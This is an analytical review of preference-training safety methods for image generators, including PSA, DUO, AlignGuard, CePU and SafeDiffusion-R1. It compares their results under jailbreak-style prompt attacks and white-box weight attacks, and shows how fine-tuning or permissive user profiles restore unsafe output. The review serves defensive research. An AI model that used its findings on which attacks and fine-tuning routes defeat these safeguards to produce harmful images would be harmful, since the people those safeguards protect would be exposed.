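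The L1 user allows almost everything, so the pictures should be flagged nearly as often as the untrained model's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, IP falls by about half for this user, and the strictest profile lowers it only a little further, so most of the effect there is the same for everyone. Lei and colleagues write that PSA relaxes over-cautious limits for permissive users, but such users still seem to lose much of what they allow. On Stable Diffusion XL, the profile makes a much bigger difference.

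Greater strictness also makes images match harmless prompts less closely. On Stable Diffusion XL, CLIPScore for COCO captions falls from 36.36 with L1 to 34.30 with L5, while the untrained model scores 36.04.

Lei and colleagues use a pass rate that penalises over-caution. GPT-4.1-mini looks at each picture together with the user's profile, and passes it only if it contains nothing the user bans and clearly shows any allowed content that the prompt asked for. On Stable Diffusion XL, PSA's pictures passed 68.4% of the time, against 19.3% for the untrained model. The best alternative, in which a language model rewrote each prompt to suit the user before AlignGuard generated the picture, passed 57.2% of the time. For users who were not in the training data, PSA's rate was 65.2%. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the majority of three human experts in 84% of 120 cases. But the pass rate doesn't show how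 many of the failed pictures were too cautious and how many were unsafe.

### Could a profile loosen protection?

In the third row of the rule, training makes an unsafe picture more likely. The pictures come from FLUX.1-dev, which follows unsafe prompts more reliably than the models being trained, so a permissive profile could in principle make those models better at drawing harmful content. Lei and colleagues give an example profile that bans violence but allows self-harm, and it is not obvious that a generator should follow such a profile.

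The profile is also just an input, so a child can claim to be 35, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can choose the most permissive profile. Lei and colleagues recommend that deployed systems have a fixed "Universal Safety Floor" for content such as child sexual abuse material, with personal choice only above it, but they did not test this. Their results are somewhat reassuring because L1's IP is below the untrained model's on every set of prompts. However, these are averages over many kinds of harm and could hide an increase in a category that L1 allows.

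Guessing people's limits from their religion or health also risks stereotyping them. The L5 profile describes a child with an intellectual disability, and a model that learned from such profiles might give an adult with the same disability a child's limits. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise services to let users set their limits directly. In their test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pass rate was 51.2% with explicit lists of banned and allowed content alone, 38.4% with personal attributes alone, and 64.3% with both, so following this advice may reduce accuracy somewhat.

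### Adding harmless neighbours to the pairs

Park and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to include similar harmless concepts in the pairs. In the street scene, the preferred picture could show the man with ketchup on his shirt instead of a clean one. If K is the change in error from whatever identifies the stain as ketchup, then:

d_safe − d_unsafe = (B + R + K) − (B + R + W) = K − W

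Both images now contain a red stain, so the stain cancels along with the man and the street. Forgetting red stains no longer lowers the loss, and the model has to learn the difference between ketchup and blood. Pairing a kitchen knife with a knife attack, or a classical nude with pornography, would work the same way. Developers would probably have to mix such pairs with ordinary ones, because two nearly identical pictures give the model little to learn from.

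Park and colleagues leave this for future work, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. AlignGuard's consistency term uses safe prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones, but rewriting has already removed the disputed content, so the preferred picture shows a clean shirt rather than one with a harmless stain. T2I-SPO's training includes pairs of safe pictures, but these are general ones, not selected for their resemblance to anything unsafe. PSA's reversed pairs do teach a generator to keep disputed content, but only for particular users, and the L1 results suggest they do so incompletely.

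Even if the remedy works, it has a drawback. A generator that has learned to draw red stains whenever they aren't blood would also draw a baby asleep in a puddle of red paint. Cheng and colleagues excluded this prompt and others like it because people can use them to get pictures that look violent.

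## Where do unsafe images still get through?

On the CoProV2 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignGuard has an inappropriate probability (IP) of 0.07, so the detectors flag about 7 pictures for every 100 unsafe prompts. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would produce about 700 flagged pictures daily if one request in a hundred (10,000 a day) was unsafe.

### How many of the 700 are really unsafe?

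Detectors make mistakes in both directions. Let p be the true share of unsafe pictures, f the share of safe pictures that the detectors flag by mistake, and m the share of unsafe pictures that they miss. Then:

flagged share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f)

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of safety methods, gives a rough value for m. Three people labelled 250 pictures as safe or unsafe, and their majority label was compared with the combined result from NudeNet and LlavaGuard. The detectors missed 11% of the unsafe pictures and flagged 10% of the safe ones. These rates are only a guide, because AlignGuard's IP uses Q16 instead of LlavaGuard. Alam and colleagues dropped Q16 because earlier research had found it unreliable.

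The table shows how many of 10,000 pictures would really be unsafe, given 700 flags.

| False alarms among safe pictures | Unsafe pictures missed | Truly unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, the IP of harmless COCO captions | 11% | 120 |
| None | None | 700 |
| None | 11% | 790 |
| None | 50% | 1,400 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, false alarms alone would produce more than 700 flags, which would make the answer negative. The rate evidently depends on the pictures, and AlignGuard's bland substitutes probably caused fewer false alarms than the pictures in that check.

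IP also averages over prompts, whereas a user can try the same prompt repeatedly. If every picture had an independent 7% chance of being unsafe, ten tries would produce at least one unsafe picture about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52). In practice, some prompts may produce unsafe pictures nearly every time and most may never do so, but IP could be the same if every prompt carried equal risk.

### Why pictures may hold up better than words

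After a word is erased from a model, other phrases can still produce the same picture. Park and colleagues argue that an erased model behaves as if it no longer understood the prompt but can still draw the unsafe content. DUO leaves the prompt out of its loss, so in principle its protection doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded.

Preference training covers only images that resemble those in the pairs. DUO's nudity pairs all come from the single prompt "naked", so the model may not have learned to avoid very different nude scenes.

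It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from using pictures. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) still uses concept erasure but treats a concept as a distribution instead of a single keyword. This made the erased content considerably harder for attacks to recover than keyword erasure did. Covering a concept broadly may therefore matter as much as switching from words to pictures.

AlignGuard also resists attack prompts fairly well, even though its loss attaches a prompt to every pair and Park and colleagues' argument for leaving out the prompt therefore doesn't apply to it. Liu and colleagues used four published attack methods to turn CoProV2 test prompts into ones that look innocent, and measured IP on the results. The last row gives the figures for ordinary CoProV2 prompts.

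| Prompts | Untrained | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary unsafe prompts | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard lowers IP by 81% to 85% on the four sets of adversarial prompts, compared with 36% to 63% for ESD-u. But three of the sets, MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt and P4D, hardly test resistance to attack. ESD-u scores almost the same on them as on ordinary unsafe prompts, so disguising the prompts gained the attacker almost nothing. Only Ring-A-Bell clearly raised IP, and it did so by a similar factor for both methods (from 0.22 to 0.43 for ESD-u and from 0.07 to 0.12 for AlignGuard). AlignGuard's advantage on that set therefore comes mostly from its lower starting point.

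Liu and colleagues don't say whether they tailored the attack prompts to AlignGuard or to the untrained model. Prompts tailored to the untrained model would be an easier test than a real attacker could pose, since the attacker could tailor prompts to AlignGuard itself.

### DUO under attack, and an independent rerun

Park and colleagues report that DUO defended against nearly 90% of attacks aimed at generating nudity. It did less well on violence, for which they give only plots. They attribute the weaker result to violence being a more abstract and complex concept.

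Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) retrained DUO from its published code at four values of β in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. For nudity, they used the same 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts as Park and colleagues. For violence, they used 150 ordinary I2P prompts that are especially likely to produce inappropriate pictures, and judged the results with Q16. Similarity is one minus LPIPS.

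| β | Nudity: defence success | Nudity: similarity | Violence: defence success | Violence: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90% | 0.54 | 61% | 0.32 |
| 500 | 93% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 0.77 | 61% | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 44% | 0.80 | 19% | 0.92 |

The rerun confirms the claim for nudity at the two values of β that Park and colleagues recommend, but the sample is small. A 93% success rate means 7 failures in 95 pictures, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

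For violence, a quarter of the pictures still got through at the best setting, even with undisguised prompts. Lowering β from 500 to 250 should have made the model safer but made it less safe. One possible explanation is that the Q16 classifier labels distorted pictures as disturbing, since the pictures at β = 250 have little in common with the original model's.

Shin and colleagues' main finding is that combining safeguards doesn't necessarily give more protection. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion or a similar method, SAFREE, to DUO brought little improvement for nudity, and at β = 500, SAFREE reduced the success rate from 93% to 84%. Shin and colleagues explain that a model trained with DUO no longer responds to the unsafe words on these methods' lists, so steering away from those words has little effect. This doesn't affect Park and colleagues' advice to combine DUO with data filtering or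 a safety checker, because neither depends on how the trained model responds to words.

### Removed or only avoided?

Training may teach a model to avoid nudity in response to the usual requests but leave it able to generate nudity. If training had removed that ability, nobody could get it back without teaching it to the model again. Attack prompts can't settle whether the ability is gone, because they test only some of the ways to make the model produce nudity. Someone with the weights can test many more.

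Park and colleagues ran such a test, and DUO succeeded against both kinds of attack. The model drew recognisable safe pictures in response to attack prompts, but completely corrupted ones when the attacker had the weights. Park and colleagues found this second attack hard to block reliably unless the output no longer looked like a realistic picture. They infer that a defence against someone with the weights has to remove the model's internal features completely rather than just bypass them.

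The loss may explain why some requests produce garbage instead of a safe picture. A matched pair teaches the model what to draw in place of an unsafe picture, such as a clothed woman in the forest instead of a naked one. This works when a request leads to the unsafe picture in roughly the same way as in training. When a request leads there in an unfamiliar way, the model may have learned to avoid the unsafe picture without learning what to draw instead, so it produces garbage. That outcome is fine for safety, and the damage seems confined to unusual inputs, since DUO's FID on COCO captions hardly changed after training on nudity.

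But garbage output doesn't prove that the content is gone, and two other results suggest that much of DUO's effect is avoidance. One is that Park and colleagues recommend a smaller β for nudity when attackers have the weights. The milder training at β = 500 apparently blocked the prompts but left too much of the underlying ability in place. Their violence samples don't follow this pattern, because those for the weights attack come from a model with β = 1,000, and they don't explain the choice.

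Shin and colleagues found that models trained with DUO still contain internal representations of harmful content. They modified Safe Latent Diffusion to steer generation away from these representations instead of from words. This raised the share of nudity attacks stopped at β = 1,000 from 72% to 99%, but lowered similarity to the original model's pictures from 0.77 to 0.63. Even at β = 250, where DUO alone stopped 90% of the attacks, the combination stopped all of them. Steering away from a representation can help only if the model still responds to it.

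DUO still compares well with other methods when attackers have the model's weights. *SuMa* (2025), which presents a rival approach, counts DUO among the few methods that protected a model against what appears to be the same weights-based attack. In a second test with access to the weights, Park and colleagues found that DUO balanced safety and preservation better than the erasure methods they compared. Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard only with text, so how well it resists an attacker with the weights is unknown.

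### What later training can undo

People who download an image generator often train it further, for example on their own drawings or on medical scans. They may have no interest in unsafe images, but the new training changes the same weights that the safety training changed, and it doesn't reward the model for staying safe.

Alam and colleagues tested eleven safety methods, mostly forms of concept erasure such as ESD, UCE and MACE. They fine-tuned each protected model on harmless pictures, then measured how often it produced harmful pictures from unsafe prompts. Several models that had been safe produced explicit or violent pictures again. FID improved for all eleven and CLIPScore didn't fall for any, so a developer who checked only these scores would have considered the fine-tuning a success.

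It is harder to say how much protection the models lost. The robustness score in *SPQR* is:

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Here Δ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. R is 0.5 when harmfulness does not change, so R is not the share of protection that survives. Some published scores seem impossible under this formula. The safety method SalUn had a harmfulness of only 0.2% before fine-tuning, so harmfulness could hardly fall further and R should be at most about 0.55, but its published score is 0.73.

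The scores are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than as absolute measurements. At face value, four of the eleven methods score below 0.5 after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs with English captions, and six do when the captions are in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. For six methods, training only a small LoRA did less harm than retraining the whole denoising network, but for four it did more.

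*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), a smaller study, reports similar results for model editing, which changes selected behaviour by altering the weights. Safety editing of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the number of unsafe pictures in a small test from 10 to 2, but later fine-tuning weakened the effect. On FLUX, 12 of 43 pictures that had been classed as safe lost that label after fine-tuning, though some may have been classed as undecided rather than unsafe.

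Neither study includes DUO or AlignGuard, and no fine-tuning test of either has turned up elsewhere. There is some reason to expect the same weakness in both, because preference training deliberately keeps the model close to the original. If the model mostly avoids unsafe content but can still produce it, a fairly small change to the weights might bring it back. But methods differed so much in *SPQR* that the result for one is a poor guide to another. ESD, which trains the denoising network as DUO and AlignGuard do, ranked in the middle after fine-tuning with English captions but near the bottom after fine-tuning with captions in the other languages.

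A common test would help, and *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for one. It runs twelve safety methods through the same nine measures, including three kinds of attack. All but one of the methods use the same version of Stable Diffusion 1.4. DUO and AlignGuard are not among the twelve, but outside researchers can add methods without changing the core program. The software does not measure what happens after further training.

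### Does merging make the protection hard to reverse?

Liu and colleagues claim that merging AlignGuard's LoRA into the weights before release makes the safety training hard to reverse "without re-training", but they offer no experiment to support this.

The claim is reasonable within its limits. Someone who receives only the merged weights can't tell which part of each weight came from the LoRA, just as nobody can recover two numbers from their sum. Merging is also practical because the released model has the same structure as the original, so it runs at the same speed and works with existing software.

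However, the condition about retraining excludes the main threat, because anyone can train an openly released model further. The results in *SPQR* suggest that safety can erode even when nobody is trying to remove it. Merging doesn't make the correction larger or spread it more deeply through the network.

The claim also assumes that the original weights stay private, but they were public for every model in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Merging is therefore most useful for a new model whose developer never publishes the version without the LoRA. Merging adds little for a model that stays on a company's own servers, because users can't access the LoRA anyway.

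### Harms outside the training pairs

AlignGuard's result on 200 unseen concepts suggests that it transfers well to new ones, but it may not cover every kind of harm. Liu and colleagues mention misinformation as one of the dangers of image generators, yet none of their seven categories is devoted to it. A fake photograph of a real politician embracing a dictator contains no blood, nudity or weapons. The same picture with two invented people would be harmless, so the harm depends on a fact about the world that isn't visible in the picture.

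Substituting a safer image can also leave part of the harm in place. If someone asks for a sexual picture of a named actor, a trained model may return a clothed picture of the same actor. That is much better, but it is still a fake picture of a real person, and in another context it could mislead viewers or humiliate the actor.

Park and colleagues list copyright infringement and privacy violations among the risks of image generators, but they trained DUO only on nudity and violence. Extending it to copyright and privacy may be difficult. *SuMa* reports an attempt to use DUO to erase Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat, with an ordinary cat as the safe counterpart. It failed because the two cats look too similar. Close pairs help the model keep what the pictures share, and these pictures share nearly everything, including much of what makes Grumpy Cat recognisable. Erasing a copyrighted cartoon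 mouse would probably raise the same problem.

### Harms that the detectors miss

IP doesn't count harms that detectors can't recognise, so a model with a low score could still produce many images that contain them. DUO's test for nudity counts only certain exposed body parts, so a sexual scene counts as a successful defence if clothing or the camera angle hides those parts.

Park and colleagues also used NudeNet to screen DUO's training pictures, generating a new picture whenever it found no nudity in the unsafe half of a pair or some in the safe half. This check is sensible, but the same program was then used both to select the examples and to grade the results. If NudeNet tends to miss nudity in paintings, for instance, such nudity could get into the preferred pictures and go undetected in the test. Shin and colleagues' rerun doesn't remove this problem for nudity, because they used NudeNet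 as well.

Detectors also miss some subjects more often than others. In the check by Alam and colleagues, NudeNet and LlavaGuard missed 8% of unsafe pictures involving weapons but 17% of those involving violence. The check covered nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood, which are all fairly easy to see. Harassment and hatred often depend on who is in the picture and what a gesture or symbol means, so detectors could miss them much more often.

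## Does the method work on few-step generators, and are fixed pairs needed?

Nearly all the results so far come from models that take about fifty steps to generate an image. Developers increasingly release distilled models, which take between one and eight. They make these by training a student model to do in one step what the original model, the teacher, does in many. The student also learns to generate the teacher's unsafe images. Patel and colleagues found more nudity in one distilled model's images than in its teacher's, but almost no change for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (291 NudeNet detections on I2P before distillation and 290 after).

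CePU, published in October 2026, argues that DPO, DUO and AlignGuard work poorly on distilled models because all three losses rely on errors in predicting noise. CePU uses a different error.

### Why the noise error can mislead

In an ordinary diffusion model, subtracting the noise estimate gives a prediction of the clean picture. The errors of the two are proportional:

error in the clean picture = (1 − α)/α × error in the noise

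Here α is the share of the original picture that remains, as in SDEdit. At any given noise level, a training step that lowers one error therefore lowers the other.

Some distilled models calculate their output differently. A latent consistency model (LCM), a common type, mixes some of the noisy input back in:

output = c_skip × noisy picture + c_out × clean picture implied by the noise estimate

If c_skip were 0.2 and c_out 0.8, even a perfect noise estimate would leave some noise in the output, so a low noise error would no longer mean a good picture. The noise error and the output error stay proportional only if c_skip is 0 and c_out is 1. But in the standard settings for these models, both constants are very close to these values at all but the lowest noise levels, so the mismatch is probably small.

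Patel and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on the constants. A consistency model learns to predict the same clean picture from every noise level, which lets it finish in a few rounds. Neither the noise error nor the error in the clean picture measures whether predictions at different noise levels agree. When the researchers compared intermediate pictures with the final one, the distilled model's picture had settled within a few rounds, while the ordinary model's kept changing for much longer. A distilled model therefore has few chances to move away from an unsafe picture once it has started one.

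### How CePU compares predictions

In each training step, the program picks a noise level t and a slightly lower level s, 20 levels down on a scale of 1,000. It adds the same random noise to the same picture at both levels, and the model predicts the clean picture from each version. If f is the prediction, the consistency error is:

G = ‖f(t) − f(s)‖²

CePU puts this error into the usual preference loss:

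D_safe = G(trained, safe) − G(reference, safe)

D_unsafe = G(trained, unsafe) − G(reference, unsafe)

loss = −log σ(−β × (D_safe − D_unsafe)) + λ × R

The loss falls when the trained model's predictions at two noise levels agree more closely on the safe picture, or less closely on the unsafe one. Both pictures are paired with the unsafe prompt, as in AlignGuard's alignment term. The prediction at the lower noise level is a fixed target, so each training step changes only the prediction at the higher level.

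Agreement alone doesn't make a prediction right, since a model that predicted the same grey square from both levels would agree with itself perfectly. The retention term R guards against this:

R = ‖trained model's f(t) − reference model's f(s)‖²

It uses the safe picture with the safe prompt and keeps the trained model's prediction close to the original model's. Its weight, λ, is 10 for nudity and 100 for celebrities.

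The preference part of the loss leaves out something that the exact mathematics includes. Patel and colleagues divide the path from the clean picture to a noisy one into small steps, so that the total error of a prediction is the sum of the changes from step to step. Squaring a sum gives the square of each change plus products of every pair of changes:

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

CePU keeps the squares and drops the products, because calculating them would require predictions all along the path instead of at two neighbouring levels.

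An example in Patel and colleagues' appendix shows that dropping part of the exact formula can reverse the result. Suppose the trained model's prediction changes by +1 and then −1, while the reference model's changes by 0 and then +1. The trained model ends exactly on the clean picture and the reference model misses it by 1, so the trained model scores better under the exact formula. CePU instead adds up the squares of the changes, which gives 2 for the trained model and 1 for the reference model, so the reference model scores better. The two formulas are guaranteed to agree only when the dropped part is smaller than the part that remains. Patel and colleagues call their version a heuristic and base their case for it on experiments.

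### Nudity on two distilled models

CePU was tested on DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a latent consistency model based on Stable Diffusion, and on SD-Turbo, which was distilled by a different method. Every preference method was trained for 500 steps on the same 800 SDEdit pairs, with a LoRA of the same size. The comparison also includes PSO, an earlier preference method for distilled models that was not designed to remove unsafe content.

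The test prompts came from I2P and four attack methods, and the models generated each image in four steps. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, not counting feet, bellies or armpits. LPIPS measures how much the images for 1,000 harmless prompts changed, so lower is better.

| Training | DreamShaper-V8-LCM: detections | LPIPS | SD-Turbo: detections | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
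| None | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 260 | 0.077 | 60 | 0.157 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.054 | 98 | 0.084 |
| PSO | 158 | 0.107 | 143 | 0.090 |
| AlignGuard | 217 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

CePU left the fewest detections on both models. It also changed harmless pictures least on SD-Turbo, but DUO and plain Diffusion-DPO changed them less on DreamShaper. Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison at several values of β, and their plots show that CePU balanced safety and preservation better.

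However, the older losses also worked well. Diffusion-DPO, DUO and AlignGuard removed 90% to 93% of the detections on DreamShaper and 89% to 98% on SD-Turbo. On the I2P prompts alone, DreamShaper's detections fell from 744 to between 8 and 12 with the older losses and to 4 with CePU. Most of CePU's advantage on DreamShaper came from two sets of MMA-Diffusion prompts, where 112 detections remained with CePU and between 184 and 266 with the older losses.

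The paper illustrates the supposed weakness of the noise error with sample pictures from SD-Turbo. AlignGuard's loss removed 98% of detections on the same model. The samples may come from a different target or training setting, but they are weak evidence against such a large reduction.

The test also used a reduced version of AlignGuard. All methods left the cross-attention layers untrained, as DUO does, and each trained one LoRA for nudity, so the test compares the losses, not the complete methods. That makes it fairer than most comparisons in this field, although Patel and colleagues ran it and chose the settings.

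Preference training also compared well with concept erasure. The erasure method FADE left only 57 detections on DreamShaper, but its LPIPS of 0.413 was about five times CePU's. ESD-u cut detections on SD-Turbo to 33, but its LPIPS was higher still, at 0.479.

### Celebrities and objects

The evidence that older losses transfer poorly comes mainly from attempts to make distilled models forget a celebrity. The rejected picture shows Angelina Jolie, for example, and the preferred one shows an unnamed woman in the same scene. After training, Patel and colleagues ran a celebrity detector on 64 pictures from prompts that named Jolie and 64 for each of four other actors. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector recognised the named actor.

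| Training | V8: Jolie | V8: other actors | V7: Jolie | V7: other actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 68 | 80 | 69 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0 | 9 | 25 | 46 |
| DUO | 0 | 26 | 28 | 42 |
| PSO | 0 | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| AlignGuard | 0 | 33 | 34 | 54 |
| CePU | 0 | 55 | 19 | 50 |

V8 is the DreamShaper model from the nudity test, and V7 is an earlier version. On V8, every method removed Jolie completely, but the older losses also made the other actors much harder to recognise. The pattern was similar when Brad Pitt was the target, with other actors recognised in 59% of pictures after CePU and in 25% to 47% after the older losses. The other actors probably became harder to recognise because every pair replaces a famous face with an ordinary one, so the model can learn to avoid famous faces in general.

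V7 fits the claim of weak forgetting better. AlignGuard's loss left Jolie recognisable in about a third of the pictures. But CePU left her recognisable in only 12 of 64, and PSO in fewer still, though PSO damaged the pictures of the other actors much more.

These results don't establish that the consistency error caused CePU's lead. CePU also has the retention term, with a weight of 100, to limit collateral damage. Plain Diffusion-DPO has no such term, and DUO and AlignGuard have different ones. Adding CePU's retention term to the older losses would show how much of the lead comes from the consistency error.

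To remove whole objects, such as a church or a golf ball, all the preference methods were trained without a preferred picture. On average over ten classes, a classifier recognised the unwanted object in 64% of the untrained model's pictures. This fell to 9% with Diffusion-DPO, 15% with DUO, 18% with AlignGuard and zero with CePU. Some objects remained far more often than these averages suggest, with French horns in 90% of the pictures under AlignGuard's loss and golf balls in 55% under DUO's. DUO changed the pictures of other objects least, with an LPIPS of 0.063 against 0.090 for CePU. The test supports CePU's loss, but it doesn't show whether matched pairs help, because none of the methods paired the rejected picture with a safe one.

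CePU also removed a concept with little effect on similar ones. After training against German shepherds, the classifier no longer recognised any in the generated images, while its average score for five similar breeds fell only from 79% to 78%.

### Safety training before or after distillation

A developer who controls the whole process could train the ordinary model for safety and then distil it. Patel and colleagues tried both this order and the reverse with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training the ordinary model with DUO reduced its NudeNet detections on I2P from 291 to 21, and the model distilled from it had 20. Training an already distilled model with CePU reduced its detections from 290 to 19. The two safety-trained distilled models had practically the same CLIPScore.

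The main difference was compute. Distillation took about 24 hours on four graphics cards, whereas CePU took 15 minutes on one. Training a distilled model directly is therefore attractive to developers who already have one, but it saves no compute for those who plan to distil a model anyway.

The result is also a rare sign that DUO's protection can survive further training. It offers only limited reassurance, because distillation trains the student to copy a teacher that is already safe. Fine-tuning on someone's own pictures gives the model no safe teacher to copy, and several other safety methods lost protection after such fine-tuning.

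### Learning from fresh pictures

DUO, AlignGuard and CePU all learn from fixed pairs made before training begins. The rejected images come from the original model, so they may not cover the unsafe images that the model generates as training changes it. *SafeDiffusion-R1*, a paper from May 2026, makes this objection and proposes training the model on new images it generates along the way.

Something has to score those pictures. The method uses HPSv2, a CLIP-based model that predicts human preferences and represents both texts and pictures as lists of numbers. The researchers wrote five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". Subtracting the average of the unsafe phrases from that of the safe ones gives a direction, v, that points from unsafe towards safe. If a prompt leans towards the unsafe side, the program shifts it before scoring:

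steered prompt = prompt + α × v, rescaled to length 1

reward = similarity between the picture and the steered prompt

Here α, set to 0.5, is the strength of the shift. It would raise a prompt's similarity to v from −0.1 to about +0.37, well onto the safe side. The generator still receives the original words. For the bloodstained man, it would therefore get a higher reward for a picture that fits a safer version of the request, much as AlignGuard favours a clean shirt when the prompt mentions blood.

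The model draws several pictures for each prompt, 16 in the main experiments, and the program compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four pictures receive rewards of 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty limits how much the model can change at once. This procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from work on language models. It still compares better pictures with worse ones, but nobody has to prepare or label them in advance.

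The paper describes this as training without supervised data. The method avoids paired pictures, but it needs about 1,900 unsafe prompts, written by the language model Grok, and HPSv2 was trained on people's choices between pictures.

### What the fresh pictures achieve

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the standard version of the method reduced NudeNet detections on I2P from 646 to 31, and the share of pictures flagged by Q16 from 48.9% to 18.1%. A version that used only unsafe phrases left 15 detections, but Q16 flagged 33.4% of its pictures. The abstract of *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives 15 detections and 18.07% together, as if one model had achieved both. Most of the detections left by either version are feet, bellies and armpits. Without those, the standard version had 4 detections and the other had 3, so the two differ little in nudity.

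Although the unsafe training prompts were all about nudity, the standard version also reduced the share flagged for violence from 46% to 17% and for self-harm from 48% to 16%. AlignGuard's safety experts showed the same kind of transfer, so this effect doesn't depend on freshly generated images.

The effect on ordinary pictures is mixed. The GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, but training included more than 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's. Without them, the score rose only to 44.1%. FID on COCO captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, while the match between pictures and captions barely changed. The paper attributes the higher FID to training on generated pictures, but AlignGuard also trains on generated pictures, and its FID rose by only about one point on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

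Training needs a safe target, but the target doesn't have to be a particular image. When the researchers rewarded the model only for images that did not match unsafe prompts, nudity almost disappeared, but FID rose from 91 to 167 and the images lost their structure. With the steered reward, nudity fell even further and FID rose only to 99.

The comparison with AlignGuard in *SafeDiffusion-R1* can't show whether the new method is better than training on fixed pairs. It lists 425 NudeNet detections for AlignGuard and 31 for the new method, but AlignGuard's figure comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the other from version 1.4. The overall Q16 figures are close, at 19.8% for AlignGuard and 18.1% for the new method. However, AlignGuard's overall figure is hard to trust because it is lower than all five of the category figures listed for it, which range from 20.7% to 33.3%. Two categories are missing,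 and their figures would have to be unusually low to explain the overall figure.

A fair test would train the same model on the same prompts, once with fixed pairs and once with fresh pictures, and compare the compute used as well as the results. A full run of the new method takes about 72 GPU-hours. Training AlignGuard's seven safety experts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes about 14 in total, excluding the time to make the pairs. The results so far show that a model can become much safer without fixed pairs, but they don't show that fixed pairs are worse.

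### Newer models and commercial services

Most of these experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion built around a U-Net, an older kind of network. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are diffusion transformers, which process a picture as a series of small patches. They are not safe by default. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues tested two of them on I2P, generating ten pictures per prompt. Q16 or NudeNet flagged 25% of the pictures from FLUX.1 Dev and 46% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

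In the same test, some prompts were far more likely than others to produce flagged pictures. With FLUX, 54% of the prompts produced at least one flagged picture in ten tries. If every picture had an independent 25% chance of being flagged, 94% of the prompts would have done so.

Methods developed for older networks may lose much of their effect on newer ones. Xue and colleagues adapted four of them to FLUX. Three lowered the share of flagged pictures by one to four percentage points, while the fourth, SAFREE, raised it from 25% to 30%. Their own method, SafeDIG, lowered it to 12%. SafeDIG records how the network's internal activity differs between a safe prompt and its harmful counterpart, then uses that difference to steer generation. It relies on matched prompts, but neither it nor the other four methods involve preference training.

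There is little evidence on how preference training on matched pictures affects transformers. Park's group applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3 and saw little sign of damage to ordinary pictures, but no comparable safety test on FLUX seems to have been published. When Fu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on 186,000 general preference pairs, the training badly damaged the model, and safety pairs could cause the same problem.

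DUO leaves the cross-attention layers untrained, which may also be hard to do in FLUX because parts of that model process the prompt and the image together.

Autoregressive image generators draw a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. They can calculate the probability of a picture directly, so ordinary DPO applies without needing noise errors. But *VCE* (2025), which presents a safety method for such generators, warns that applying DPO directly can make their training unstable.

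It is unclear whether any company trains a commercial image service this way. Three of the five CePU researchers work at Amazon, but Patel and colleagues report results only for openly available models. A service could also combine this training with filters, and outsiders could not then easily tell from its images which safeguard had changed the result.
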